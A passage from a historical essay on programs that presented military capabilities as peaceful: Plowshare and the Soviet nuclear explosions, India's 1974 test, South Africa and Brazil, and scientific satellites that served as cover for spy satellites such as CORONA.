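Plowshare continued long after Livermore needed an excuse to test. American weapons tests resumed in September 1961, and the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, so the AEC could have dropped the program then if it had been only a way around a ban. Instead, most of its explosions came later. Institutional habit may explain some of this, because laboratories rarely give up funding willingly, but it explains less well the long effort to make a cleaner digging explosive, which canal builders needed and the armed forces did not much want.

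Private companies also put in their own money. Industry was to pay 90 percent of the $6.5 million planned for Rulison and paid 85 percent of the $8.9 million for Rio Blanco. The gas companies had no stake in the test-ban talks. Austral Oil, the main sponsor of Rulison, paid nearly double its original estimate and earned nothing back.

Much of the science was public too. Two Livermore physicists, Harold Brown and Gerald Johnson, explained the idea to general readers in Scientific American's *Non-Military Uses of Nuclear Explosives* (1958). Their colleague Lombard (1961) wrote about it for physicists in *Plowshare*, just as testing resumed. The AEC and professional societies opened their conferences to foreigners from 1959, and by 1970 the International Atomic Energy Agency had compiled a bibliography of 1,759 works on the subject. Publication is consistent with an honest program but also with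 a campaign to change public opinion, so it is weaker evidence than the companies' money.

In 1957 Teller and his colleagues most likely believed in the technology and also saw it as a way to save their tests, though the funding and the articles are not enough to establish their intentions. Plowshare was therefore close to a dual-purpose program during the moratorium. After 1961 the military purpose mattered less, and Plowshare was mostly a civilian program run by a weapons laboratory.

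### The Soviet program

Soviet officials claimed peaceful uses for nuclear explosions before the Americans did. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, Andrei Vishinsky falsely told the United Nations that his country was using atomic energy for "blowing up mountains, changing the course of rivers, irrigating deserts". Eisenhower's science advisers later cited the speech as a reason the world might not believe similar American claims.

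Soviet diplomats changed their position once they wanted a test ban. At a conference in Geneva in September 1958, the chief Soviet delegate, Vasiliy Emelyanov, attacked Plowshare as a "cover" for evading the suspension of bomb tests. The Soviet Union started its own program in the mid-1960s, after the treaty had made underground tests legal. Alexander Zakharenkov, a chief weapons designer, headed the program.

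The Soviet program became much larger than Plowshare. Nordyke counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, using 128 explosives, while Barletta gives 116 and other published totals are higher. The totals probably differ partly because some include explosions that tested the devices themselves. Most of the explosions had yields between 2 and 20 kilotons, and civilian ministries, chiefly the Ministry of Geology, paid for most of them.

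More than half of these explosions served one of two purposes. One was *deep seismic sounding*, in which scientists recorded an explosion's waves at stations spread over hundreds or thousands of kilometers. The waves travel at different speeds through different rock, so their arrival times give a picture of the Earth's crust and the layer below it, which helped geologists look for gas. The other was hollowing out caverns in salt to store gas condensate, a liquid that comes up with natural gas. Some of these caverns later developed technical problems.

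Perhaps the most striking success came in 1966, when an explosion of about 30 kilotons sealed a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been out of control for three years. In March 1971, Soviet engineers set off three nuclear explosives to begin a canal between two rivers. The explosions created a lake, but Bunk's *How a Soviet A-Bomb Test Led the U.S. Into Climate Science* describes nuclear bombs as not very effective for building canals.

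In a 1996 technical report, an earlier version of his study, Nordyke judged that the seismic work and the stimulation of oil wells appeared to have been worth their cost, at minimal risk to the public. This assessment may be too favorable, since he had spent part of his career at Livermore and several Soviet explosions leaked radioactivity. Still, the Soviet Union used nuclear explosions as a routine industrial tool, which the United States never did. Graves attributed this to the Soviet Union's large areas of empty land and the absence of the "public problems" that Americans had.

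Some of the uses that American promoters proposed for nuclear explosions did work in the Soviet Union, which makes the promoters look less foolish. But the Soviet record does not support the canal and harbor projects they had used to promote Plowshare to the public.

### Why no treaty could separate peaceful explosions from weapons tests

A nuclear explosive for digging works in the same way as a nuclear weapon and can have the same yield. A peaceful device need not fit inside a missile or survive a flight, and it may produce less fallout, but a distant observer cannot see these differences. Seismographs record the size and location of an explosion but not its purpose. Whoever sets off a peaceful device also learns how well its design worked, which is what a weapons test is for. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, peaceful and military devices had extremely low distinguishability.

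Inspectors could in principle have examined each device before it went into the ground. For experiments in detecting underground tests, Eisenhower's science advisers suggested letting Soviet inspectors see obsolete American bombs whose design the Soviet Union already knew. This would not have worked for Plowshare in the long run, because cheap and clean digging needed the most advanced thermonuclear designs, which the United States would not show to anyone. But if it kept the devices closed to inspection, the treaty would contain "an almost unlimited means of evading a ban on nuclear weapon development". The advisers reluctantly concluded that a test ban would have to restrict peaceful explosions unless the program could be carried out openly.

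Negotiators eventually found other ways to handle the problem, none of which required them to tell the devices apart.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as underground explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border. It covered civilian projects such as canals as well as weapons tests. The AEC argued that only radioactivity above international health standards would count as a violation, and Plowshare's supporters hoped to make devices so clean that no detectable amount would cross a border. Graves thought that this was "really stretching credibility" and that nobody could have carried out the Panama project under the treaty.

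Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promised not to make nuclear explosives of any kind. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them. The AEC had already published provisional prices of about $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one. Gilinsky calls the article a dead letter in practice, as the US government came to treat all nuclear explosives as weapons. The Latin American Treaty of Tlatelolco, from the same period, also had a clause on peaceful explosions. India, which had not joined the NPT, called its 1974 test peaceful.

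The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 limited each peaceful explosion by the United States or the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons. The two countries had agreed to the same limit for weapons tests two years earlier, so neither could conduct a larger weapons test by presenting it as a civilian project, such as digging a canal. A group of explosions could exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side could identify and measure each one, and the treaty provided for site visits for this purpose. Under the treaty, testing a new explosive during its development did not count as a peaceful use.

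The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. According to Barletta, China nearly didn't join because it wanted to keep the option of peaceful explosions. The treaty has still not entered into force, but there was little peaceful work left for it to stop, since the Soviet program had ended with Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on testing in 1989.

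### Why Plowshare failed

The plans for canals and harbors failed because of fallout. Even a much cleaner explosive released some radioactivity, and a canal would have needed hundreds of explosions in another country. The 1963 treaty made the fallout a legal obstacle as well as a local danger. After the canal commission reported in 1970, the AEC had no large customer left for nuclear excavation.

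Gas stimulation could take place deep underground, so the treaty was less of a problem, but the economics were poor. By 1974 the three gas projects had cost about $82 million. The Nevada National Security Site's fact sheet cites an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 percent of this, assuming companies could sell all the gas. A profitable industry would have needed explosions in hundreds of wells over several decades. The Vietnam War was also taking money from the program, and officials increasingly worried that peaceful explosives would help other countries acquire the bomb.

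Public opposition made peaceful nuclear explosions harder to carry out in the United States. In 1967 the Columbia Gas company and the AEC proposed Project Ketch, a 24-kiloton explosion to create a gas storage cavern under a state forest in Pennsylvania. A local newspaper reported that the project, if successful, would employ two to four people. Opponents collected 4,600 signatures, and the company withdrew its application for the site in 1968. From 1970 federal law also required the AEC to publish the expected environmental effects of its projects and invite comments, which gave opponents more information and a formal way to object.

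Better public relations might have kept Plowshare going longer, but would not have made the gas profitable. In its final report, quoted by Distillations, the AEC instead emphasized public reaction, concluding that "the whole concept tends to appall people".

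## India's 1974 nuclear test and South Africa's explosives program

While American engineers were giving up on using nuclear explosions to dig canals and extract natural gas, officials in India and South Africa cited such civilian uses to justify developing nuclear explosives. India tested a device on 18 May 1974. South Africa began work on peaceful nuclear explosions around 1971 and had turned that work into a weapons program by the end of the decade.

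### How India came to test

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. Eight days later Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's Department of Atomic Energy, said on All India Radio that 50 atomic bombs would cost less than 100 million rupees, about $21 million. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022) reports that he based his estimates on what he said was an American paper on underground nuclear explosions. The figures were meant to interest people in Plowshare, the US program for civilian uses of nuclear explosions, but they became an argument for an Indian bomb.

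Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb on moral and economic grounds, but many members of his own Congress party wanted one. On 27 November 1964 an opposition party introduced a motion in parliament to manufacture nuclear weapons. Shastri defeated it, but he made a concession by saying that Bhabha wanted to develop nuclear devices for peaceful uses. Abraham and Ramana, two critics of India's nuclear program, quote Shastri as speaking of "big tunnels" and of wiping out mountains.

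The CIA saw the resulting explosives project as a political compromise. Sarkar quotes the agency as saying that opponents of a bomb could claim to have upheld India's public position, while supporters could feel that the coming year would not be "lost" for weapons development.

American officials soon began to worry about what they called the "Plowshare loophole". *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) notes that a US intelligence estimate in October 1965 suggested India might present an underground test as peaceful. Yet earlier that year Jerome Wiesner, a scientist President Johnson had sent to India, had suggested helping Bhabha use nuclear explosives to make harbors and reservoirs. Arms control experts in Washington rejected the idea.

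The plutonium for the test came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised Canada to use the reactor and its products for "peaceful purposes only", and accepted a similar condition for the heavy water. A bomb would have broken these promises, but Indian officials could argue that a peaceful explosion did not.

Both suppliers rejected that argument before the test. In 1970 the United States told India that it could not distinguish the technology of a peaceful device from that of a weapon, and that using the plutonium for either would be incompatible with the guarantee. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau also warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

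Indira Gandhi, prime minister since 1966, approved the device on 7 September 1972 while touring the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) says she verbally authorized the scientists to build it and prepare a test. The historian George Perkovich also dates her formal approval to that month, but conjectures that support in principle was firm by late 1971.

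No more than 75 scientists and engineers worked on the device between 1967 and 1974. They deliberately kept few records, so most of the history comes from what participants said years later. The soldiers who dug the shaft at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, thought they were digging a well. Apart from the project's staff, only Gandhi and two close advisers knew about it for most of that time, and both advisers opposed the test to some degree. Accounts differ on whether the defense minister learned of the test ten days beforehand or only afterward.

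All India Radio announced an explosion "for peaceful purposes". *Review—Ploughshares and Swords* (Reyes, 2023) quotes Gandhi calling India a "nuclear country, not a nuclear weapons country". In October 1997, Raja Ramanna, who had led the team, told the Press Trust of India: "The Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now".

### Two readings of the test

Many critics regard the peaceful label as cover for a weapon. Abraham and Ramana argue that India's leaders needed the label for two reasons. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, had made India a leading advocate of nuclear disarmament, so an open weapons test would have damaged its reputation. The label also let officials claim that they had kept to the terms for the CIRUS reactor.

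Ramanna's admission is better evidence of what the device was than of whether Gandhi meant to build an arsenal. It is credible because he knew the project as well as anyone and was contradicting the official account. But he explained it by saying that "a gun is a gun", whether someone fires it at a person or at the ground. That remark describes the device, and he was in a weaker position to know Gandhi's intentions.

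Other aspects of the test looked less like a weapons project. In 1975 Ramanna and a colleague presented a technical paper on the explosion at an international conference on peaceful nuclear explosions in Vienna. Milo Nordyke of the Livermore laboratory, who later wrote the history of the Soviet program, concluded that the available evidence pointed to a peaceful use. He accepted India's figures for the depth and yield, and found that the device had probably gone off in hard, dry rock of a kind engineers might want to excavate. The rock type is weak evidence of a peaceful purpose, because a weapons test can take place in the same rock.

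India's actions after the 1974 test are harder to reconcile with the view that it used civilian engineering as a cover for a bomb program. A government doing so would normally be expected to continue with the bomb, but India did not test again until 1998, and according to the National Security Archive, its government made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s.

In *The Imagined Arsenal*, Joshi (2015) looked for signs of such a program in the papers of senior Indian officials. He found that in 1973 a high-level committee planning defense spending had told the cabinet that China's use of nuclear weapons could be ruled out. In mid-1974 the chiefs of staff prepared a new threat assessment that did not mention India's own explosion.

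In December 1974 the Finance Ministry mentioned India's nuclear test while refusing the Defense Ministry's request for more money. It argued that Pakistan now had to consider that India might drop a small nuclear weapon on it. The Defense Ministry replied in January 1975 that India had neither a tactical nuclear weapon nor a way to deliver one. It told the cabinet that the explosion "plays no part whatsoever in our defense preparedness".

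The Finance and Defense Ministries were arguing about a budget. If the explosion deterred Pakistan, the government could spend less on conventional forces, so the Finance Ministry had a reason to exaggerate its value and the Defense Ministry had a reason to dismiss it. Joshi therefore checked whether India had been developing a delivery system. He found that until at least May 1976, India's missile plans did not include a ballistic missile that could carry a nuclear weapon. The air force wanted new strike aircraft for conventional bombing. India bought Jaguars in 1978, but when engineers tried to adapt them for nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, there was too little room between the aircraft and the ground.

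Sarkar gives more weight to the delivery systems India could have used later. Before the test, India's space program had acquired rocket technology that could also be used for missiles. A British government panel judged in 1966 that India's existing Canberra bombers could reach Chinese cities if refueled in flight. So India had a possible means of delivery, though it would still have had to turn an experimental device into a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

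The greater difficulty for Joshi's reading is that the people who wrote most of these documents had no part in the decision. The 1973 committee did not mention Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, but the political scientist Jacques Hymans writes that intelligence about it had reached Gandhi and that she may have wanted a test partly in response. Disagreement between two ministries is good evidence that the armed forces had no nuclear plan, but much weaker evidence of what the prime minister intended. Joshi acknowledges that no record of her thinking is available. He also allows that a longer-term fear of China may have played a part, since the assessments covered only the next few years.

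His findings also leave it unclear why India tested at all. If the purpose was engineering, one explosion was not enough, and India never went on to excavate a mine or a harbor with nuclear explosives. The test did revive Gandhi's popularity. On the day it took place, the US embassy suggested that she wanted to relieve the "gloom" at home and make other countries take India seriously, but admitted it had no inside knowledge of the decision.

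The evidence best fits a decision to demonstrate a latent capacity and put off deciding what to do with it. Gandhi's secretary, L. K. Jha, had recommended something similar in 1967, when he advised her not to develop nuclear weapons for the present but not to give up "in perpetuity" the right to make them.

### What the peaceful label made possible

Barletta focuses more on what the label allowed people to do than on whether it was sincere. He draws on the histories of India, South Africa, Brazil and Australia to identify three ways the label made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely.

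The idea of using nuclear explosives for civil engineering gave governments an additional reason to produce *fissile material*, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a nuclear explosive needs, and to refuse international safeguards on the plants that made it. A country that only wanted electricity could buy fuel abroad and accept inspection, but one that also wanted its own explosives to dig canals had a peaceful reason to make the material itself and refuse inspection.

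Officials could also use the label to hide work on a bomb that their government had not approved. An atomic energy agency or a branch of the armed forces could describe its research as engineering and apply for money on that basis, deceiving the rest of the government as well as foreigners.

Finally, the civilian narrative allowed supporters and opponents of the bomb to work together, because of the multivocality described in the first section. A scientist who thought nuclear weapons immoral could design an explosive for mining, and a colleague who wanted a weapon could help with the same design, without either having to compromise.

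The CIA's account of Shastri's explosives project describes this kind of cooperation, and it is strong evidence because the agency wrote it at the time. Ramanna himself may have held both views. Four years after saying the test was a bomb, he told Barletta that the program was originally inspired by a large American exhibit in Geneva about using nuclear explosives to make lakes and increase oil production.

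Such cooperation becomes harder once someone has to choose between building a weapon and building a harbor. After India's 1974 test, the peaceful label even became an obstacle to a weapon. The Defense Ministry objected to counting the explosion as a deterrent, partly because India's stated policy allowed only peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

### South Africa

Plowshare inspired South African researchers to take an interest in peaceful explosions in the 1960s. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Board formed a committee on their use in mining. In March 1971 the minister of mines, Carl de Wet, approved a research program that included work on building an explosive device. The board reported in 1974 that it could build one, and Prime Minister John Vorster approved the device's development and an underground test site.

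Sources disagree about when this became a weapons program:

| Source | Start of the weapons program |
|---|---|
| US intelligence report, 1983 | 1973 |
| F. W. de Klerk, president from 1989 to 1994 | 1974 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors | 1974 |
| Waldo Stumpf, a later head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation | 1977 |
| Officials of Armscor, the state arms company | October 1978 |

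The later dates come from the organizations that did the work. Stumpf's organization succeeded the board that started the program, so he had some interest in describing the program's origins as peaceful. De Klerk had less reason to choose an early date, since it made his country look worse, but he was not president at the time. The American report is the earliest source, but censors removed the passage that gave the basis for its claim.

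Mitchell Reiss, who studied the South African program, argues that leaders and scientists would have known that a peaceful device was equivalent to a simple bomb. Barletta accepts this in principle but points out that the first devices were too large and heavy for an aircraft to carry. They were suitable for an underground explosion, which could have been an engineering experiment or a demonstration to impress other countries.

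Peter Liberman, whose study Barletta considers perhaps the most thorough, interviewed key participants and concluded that South Africa ran a peaceful explosives program, not a bomb project, until 1977 or 1978. The armed forces had no part in the decisions and received no information about the project. The peaceful purpose also helped to overcome some scientists' moral objections. The participants were recalling events from years earlier, and people who helped to build a bomb might prefer to remember their intentions as peaceful. The exclusion of the armed forces is harder to explain that way, because a government planning to use a weapon would normally want to consult its military.

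South Africa discussed its explosives work openly at an international conference in 1970 but later made the project secret, partly to protect its uranium enrichment technology. It kept using the peaceful justification inside the program, where few outsiders could hear it. This suggests that the justification, besides deceiving foreigners, probably mattered to the participants, as one would expect from Barletta's argument about cooperation.

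His other two arguments fit South Africa less well. Vorster had approved the explosives program, so the Atomic Energy Board was not hiding it from him. Serious interest in peaceful explosions also grew because South Africa expected to master uranium enrichment. The peaceful label may therefore have provided a use for the uranium rather than the original reason to enrich it.

### Brazil and Australia

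The Brazilian Air Force comes closest to Barletta's picture of officials working without full approval. It drilled a deep shaft at its Cachimbo base in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. In late 1984 it proposed testing a device, but President João Figueiredo refused because other countries would see the explosion as an atomic bomb.

But the air force had the president's approval for part of its work. After refusing the test, Figueiredo approved a secret memorandum, dated February 1985, that authorized the air force to develop "nuclear explosives for pacific objectives". The air force used this approval to obtain money for the shaft and for research on enriching uranium. Figueiredo apparently wanted the technology without the explosion, while some officers wanted both.

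The Brazilian press revealed the shaft in 1986. Brazil's society of physicists concluded in 1990 that the shaft could hold a small nuclear test, though some members doubted that this was its purpose. That September, President Fernando Collor de Mello closed the shaft in a public ceremony and told the United Nations that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions.

Calling nuclear explosives peaceful could help a weapons program, but it did not make one inevitable. In Australia, as the first section described, some officials also saw that peaceful explosives could make a later bomb easier to build. American diplomats who visited Canberra in 1968 found officials very interested in how far they could go toward a weapon under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Australia gave up its harbor project, and after joining the treaty it accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work.

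### Would India have tested without the label?

Barletta suggests that without the idea of a peaceful explosion, India's program might not have gone forward, and Gandhi might well never have authorized a test even if a device had been ready. He says this cautiously, since nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened.

His case is strongest for the start of the program. Shastri had just defeated a motion for nuclear weapons and had appealed to the example of Mahatma Gandhi and Nehru. He could approve work on peaceful devices, but not on a bomb, without openly reversing himself. Calling the devices peaceful also gave India a legal argument for using plutonium from CIRUS, whereas an admitted weapons test would plainly have broken its promise to Canada.

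The argument is less certain for the decision to test. The United States and Canada had already told India that they would not accept a distinction between peaceful and military nuclear explosions, so Indira Gandhi could not count on the peaceful label to protect her from their reaction. A bomb also had strong support within India. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by 1967, and a later Indian government might have wanted to respond even if nobody had ever proposed civilian uses for nuclear explosives. India openly described its 1998 tests as part of a weapons program.

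On the other hand, even Gandhi's two closest advisers on the project had reservations about a test she could call peaceful, and she would probably have met more resistance to an openly military one. The peaceful label therefore seems likely to have brought India's first test forward, and may have been necessary for a test in 1974. It is much harder to argue that India would never have built a bomb without the label, and Barletta himself allows that both India and South Africa might eventually have built one anyway.

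### Tighter rules for nuclear exports

In response to the test, Canada stopped supplying India with reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union, which had tried to discourage a test, did not criticize India afterward and replaced Canada as a supplier. A supplier acting alone could not cut India off from foreign nuclear technology.

International institutions were slow to abandon the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1975, a year after India's test, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reaffirmed the promise to share the benefits of such explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board did not specify until 1979 that the peaceful uses eligible for its technical assistance excluded developing or testing a nuclear explosive.

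The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and published common guidelines in 1978. The guidelines required buyers to give a formal assurance that they would not use the exports for any nuclear explosive device, which closed the gap that India had used in its agreement with Canada.

The United States eventually put other interests ahead of these restrictions. Richelson notes that in 2006 the Bush administration was proposing to change US export law to allow full nuclear cooperation with India. The two countries signed an agreement in 2008, although India had still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

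## Scientific satellites and space launch rockets

India called its 1974 explosion peaceful partly to stay within promises it had already made. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration chose a peaceful satellite partly to establish the legal principle that a spacecraft could pass over any country without permission, so that spy satellites could follow. Rockets raise a further problem, because a country that can put a satellite into orbit has already built much of a long-range missile.

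### The idea of a harmless first satellite

A country controls the airspace above its territory and may shoot down aircraft that enter it without permission. In the early 1950s, nobody had settled how high that control reached. The United States knew little about Soviet forces and wanted to photograph them from above. Hall writes in *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* that the satellite specialists at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, all agreed by then that the most valuable first use of a satellite was to observe the Earth.

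In October 1950 Paul Kecskemeti, a RAND analyst, asked whether the Soviet Union would tolerate satellites flying over its territory. According to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, he suggested first launching a small "experimental" satellite with no camera, in orbit above the equator and well away from Soviet territory. Governments were less likely to object to research, and each flight that drew no complaint would strengthen the case for a right of passage like the one ships have on the high seas.

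Richard Bissell, an aide to the director of the CIA, made a similar proposal in September 1954, in a memo he drafted for the director to send to Eisenhower. It recommended a first launch "in a peaceful setting" that would "avoid any military stigma" and make later launches easier. The draft apparently never reached the president. These papers are better evidence that Bissell brought the policy into the CIA than that he invented it, because Kecskemeti had suggested much the same thing four years earlier. The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* nevertheless concludes from them that Bissell invented it.

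In February 1955, the Technological Capabilities Panel, a group of scientists Eisenhower had asked to study the danger of a surprise attack, gave him a secret recommendation about satellites. *Necessary Preconditions*, a history of early American space policy, quotes the panel's argument that a small satellite could set a precedent for separating "national air" from "international space". This might be useful later "when we might employ larger satellites for intelligence purposes".

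### NSC 5520

Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense for research and development, turned the recommendation into a draft policy called NSC 5520. The National Security Council, Eisenhower's committee of senior defense and foreign policy officials, endorsed it on 26 May 1955, and Eisenhower approved it the next day.

The National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955) described a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds that the Defense Department expected to launch in 1957 or 1958 for about $20 million. It would be the American contribution to the International Geophysical Year (IGY), an 18-month program in which scientists around the world would study the Earth and its atmosphere. By tracking the satellite, they could measure the drag of the upper atmosphere and the shape of the Earth's gravitational field. Tracking it would also give the military good practice for missile defense, because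 a satellite flies about as high and as fast as an intercontinental missile.

The policy also described the satellite as a test of "Freedom of Space". Officials were to seek international sponsorship "in order to emphasize its peaceful purposes", but they could not accept any arrangement implying that the satellite needed the consent of the countries it passed over. Work on the small satellite also could not hold back work on larger ones for research and "intelligence purposes". Censors kept the phrase "intelligence purposes" out of the public version until the 1990s.

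An annex by Nelson Rockefeller, Eisenhower's special assistant, dealt mostly with prestige. He described launching a satellite as a race that the United States must not lose. He also expected Soviet propaganda to exploit "imputed military hazards", and wanted the launch to have sponsors whom critics would find hard to attack.

The government publicly presented the satellite as a scientific project. On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that small satellites would let scientists everywhere make sustained observations from beyond the atmosphere. Hall writes that officials had agreed two days earlier that the announcement should not link the satellite to military missiles. In his memoirs, which NASA quotes, Eisenhower still described the satellite as "strictly" a peaceful scientific experiment. That description of the satellite was fair, but it omitted one of the government's reasons for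 launching it.

### How much overflight mattered

McDougall, in *The Heavens and the Earth*, and the historian Stephen Ambrose developed the overflight explanation in the mid-1980s. According to The Space Review, they had to guess that the censored part of NSC 5520 concerned intelligence, and the full text later confirmed this. Hall came to a similar view and called the scientific satellite a "stalking horse" for later reconnaissance satellites.

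Few historians now doubt that overflight was one of the aims, but they still disagree about how much it mattered compared with prestige and science. A month after Eisenhower's decision, the CIA explained its interest by citing the "psychological warfare value" of launching the first satellite, in a document that *Necessary Preconditions* quotes. Scientists also had their own reasons. The international body organizing the IGY had called for satellites in October 1954, before the president's panel reported. But the head of the National Science Foundation wrote in March 1955 that the American IGY committee was considering a satellite "at the suggestion of" Quarles, so the scientists' request came partly from the Defense Department itself.

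Before Sputnik, the Air Force's reconnaissance satellite, WS-117L, never received more than $15.5 million in a year, and James Killian, who chaired the president's panel, regarded it as a "peripheral project". This seems to count against the overflight explanation, since a government that badly wanted spy satellites should have paid for them. Supporters of the explanation can reply that a civilian satellite had to fly first for the plan to work, and that the U-2 spy plane was already close to flying. The low spending suggests that officials were protecting an option for the 1960s and had no urgent program to hide.

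Accounts also differ on why a committee chose the Navy's Vanguard, based on research rockets, in August 1955 over a proposal from the Army's Wernher von Braun to use the Redstone missile. In the popular account, which Invention & Technology repeats, a missile built by the designer of Germany's V-2 would have made the peaceful purpose hard to believe. McDougall also thought that overflight had probably tilted the choice. But the historian Michael Neufeld found that the committee had compared the satellites and tracking systems as well as the rockets, and that the result came down to a single vote. Quarles then argued for putting the Navy's satellite on the Army's rocket. As the policy's main author, he would hardly have done so if he had thought that the right of overflight depended on using a civilian-looking rocket.

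McDougall also speculated that the administration knowingly accepted the risk of a Soviet satellite flying first, since that too would set the precedent. The Army could probably have reached orbit in September 1956, when von Braun's Jupiter-C rocket flew with a dummy fourth stage. His commander had ordered him to personally make sure that the stage was not live. But Defense Department papers from 1956 and 1957 show that officials refused to reopen an earlier decision, which explains the order as well as McDougall's theory does. Rockefeller's annex also shows that at least one senior adviser was very anxious to win.

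The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and it passed over the United States and many other countries without formal protest. A few days later, Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the Americans a favor by establishing the freedom of space. Hall notes that by the end of 1959 a United Nations committee had accepted that spacecraft could pass over any territory, though only for peaceful uses. By then, American policy classed reconnaissance satellites as a peaceful use.

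Even so, the double-purpose satellite program produced substantial civilian science. Explorer 1, which von Braun's team launched on 31 January 1958 after Vanguard's first attempt exploded, discovered the radiation belts around the Earth. Tracking of Vanguard 1, launched that March, showed that the planet is slightly pear-shaped. When Vanguard ran over budget, the CIA put several million dollars into it at Bissell's direction.

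### Discoverer, the cover for CORONA

The next program Bissell helped to run involved much less science. On 28 February 1958 the Defense Department's new research agency, ARPA, ordered the Air Force to cancel an interim spy satellite that would have flown on the Thor missile. The cancellation was a sham, and the CIA and the Air Force secretly restarted the project under the name CORONA, as the CIA's *CORONA Program History Volume II Governmental Activities* (1976) describes. The same order allowed Thor flights to carry and recover biological specimens, and this permission became the basis of the first cover story.

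CORONA's camera fed its exposed film into a capsule. At the end of the mission the capsule separated from the satellite and fell back through the atmosphere, and an aircraft tried to catch it by its parachute over the Pacific. The planners expected to make out objects about 20 feet across, which would let them identify missile sites under construction. They asked for 12 launches and hoped to have the system operational by June 1959.

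A top-secret plan from December 1958, since released by the NRO, which runs American spy satellites, explains how officials meant to keep CORONA's cameras secret. They had first intended to hide CORONA inside WS-117L, but the press already knew WS-117L as a spy satellite. They feared that if people connected the two, hostile opinion abroad might lead high officials to cancel CORONA. They therefore announced a separate series called Discoverer, whose stated purpose was to test equipment and techniques for space flight.

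This cover story was unusual because it admitted a military sponsor. Officials hid one particular military purpose behind vaguer ones. The plan described Discoverer as a platform for experiments toward "improved military systems", with animal flights as its most public part.

They also prepared an innocent explanation for each feature that might give the satellite away:

| Suspicious feature | Planned explanation |
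|---|---|
| An orbit over the poles, and so over the Soviet Union | Safety rules in California ruled out launching east over populated land |
| A low orbit | The rocket could lift such a heavy satellite no higher |
| A capsule that returned to Earth | It stopped outsiders from intercepting the data and let engineers inspect the equipment |
| A camera, if anyone saw it | It was for observing the stars or recording the horizon |

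Some of these explanations were partly true. The safety rules were real, though they were not why the planners wanted a polar orbit. To mislead workers at the contractor, Lockheed, the plan was for the secret workshop to send other departments requests for data on subjects like navigation and infrared sensors. Some requests would concern real programs and others invented ones, so that employees would draw their own wrong conclusions.

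Under the plan, press releases were to emphasize new hardware and avoid mentioning scientific data, because of the many scientists "who claim a right to such data". Discoverer's managers needed to prevent anyone from asking for results, whereas Vanguard's managers had promised to share theirs with scientists all over the world.

The plan set aside five of the 19 available Thor rockets for biology. Two would carry mice, one would carry a primate, and two were spares. Discoverer III took off with four black mice in June 1959 but failed to reach orbit. The NRO's records include a press fact sheet about the mice. The primate never flew. Later Discoverers carried some tissue samples, radiation instruments and infrared sensors, so the scientific work was small but not entirely fictitious.

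The cameras were far more successful, but only after many failures. In August 1960 Discoverer XIV returned the first film from orbit. According to the National Security Archive, this one-day mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The government dropped the Discoverer name in early 1962 and then launched the satellites without explaining them.

Another spy satellite launched in 1960, the Navy's GRAB (Galactic Radiation and Background), had a better scientific cover story. It secretly recorded signals from Soviet radars, but it also carried working instruments that measured radiation from the Sun, and the Navy could publish those results.

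### What a launcher shares with a missile

CORONA's satellites flew on a missile with an extra stage on top. According to *Necessary Preconditions*, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile program, said 90 percent of its advances would also be useful in space. He was trying to win support for space projects, so the figure was more a selling point than a measurement. It also applies to turning a missile into a satellite launcher. Turning a launcher into a missile is harder, because a missile needs several things that a launcher doesn't.

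The most important thing they share is speed. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometers per second. A warhead needs a speed that depends on its range. Ignoring the air and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed that will carry it between two points on the ground is

v = 7.9 km/s × √(2s / (1 + s))

where *s* is the sine of half the angle between the two points, measured at the center of the Earth. For 5,500 kilometers, the usual minimum for an intercontinental missile, the formula gives about 6.1 kilometers per second, and for 10,000 kilometers about 7.2. A rocket that can reach orbit can therefore reach another continent, and usually with a heavier payload than its satellite.

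Both kinds of rocket also need several stages. The speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.3 kilometers per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometers per second, a single stage would have to be more than 95 percent propellant, leaving very little for the engines, tanks and payload. Dropping empty stages on the way up solves this problem. Engineers who have learned to separate stages and light an engine at high altitude can use those skills on either kind of rocket.

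Guidance technology transfers less completely from space launchers to missiles. If a launcher's final speed is wrong by one meter per second, its satellite ends up in an orbit a few kilometers too high or too low, which is often acceptable. The same error moves the impact point of a missile with a 10,000-kilometer range by about 6 kilometers. That might be accurate enough for a nuclear warhead aimed at a large city, but it would be too inaccurate for one aimed at a missile silo.

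Other requirements differ more:

| | Satellite launcher | Long-range missile |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Stays in orbit | Must survive a fast return through the atmosphere |
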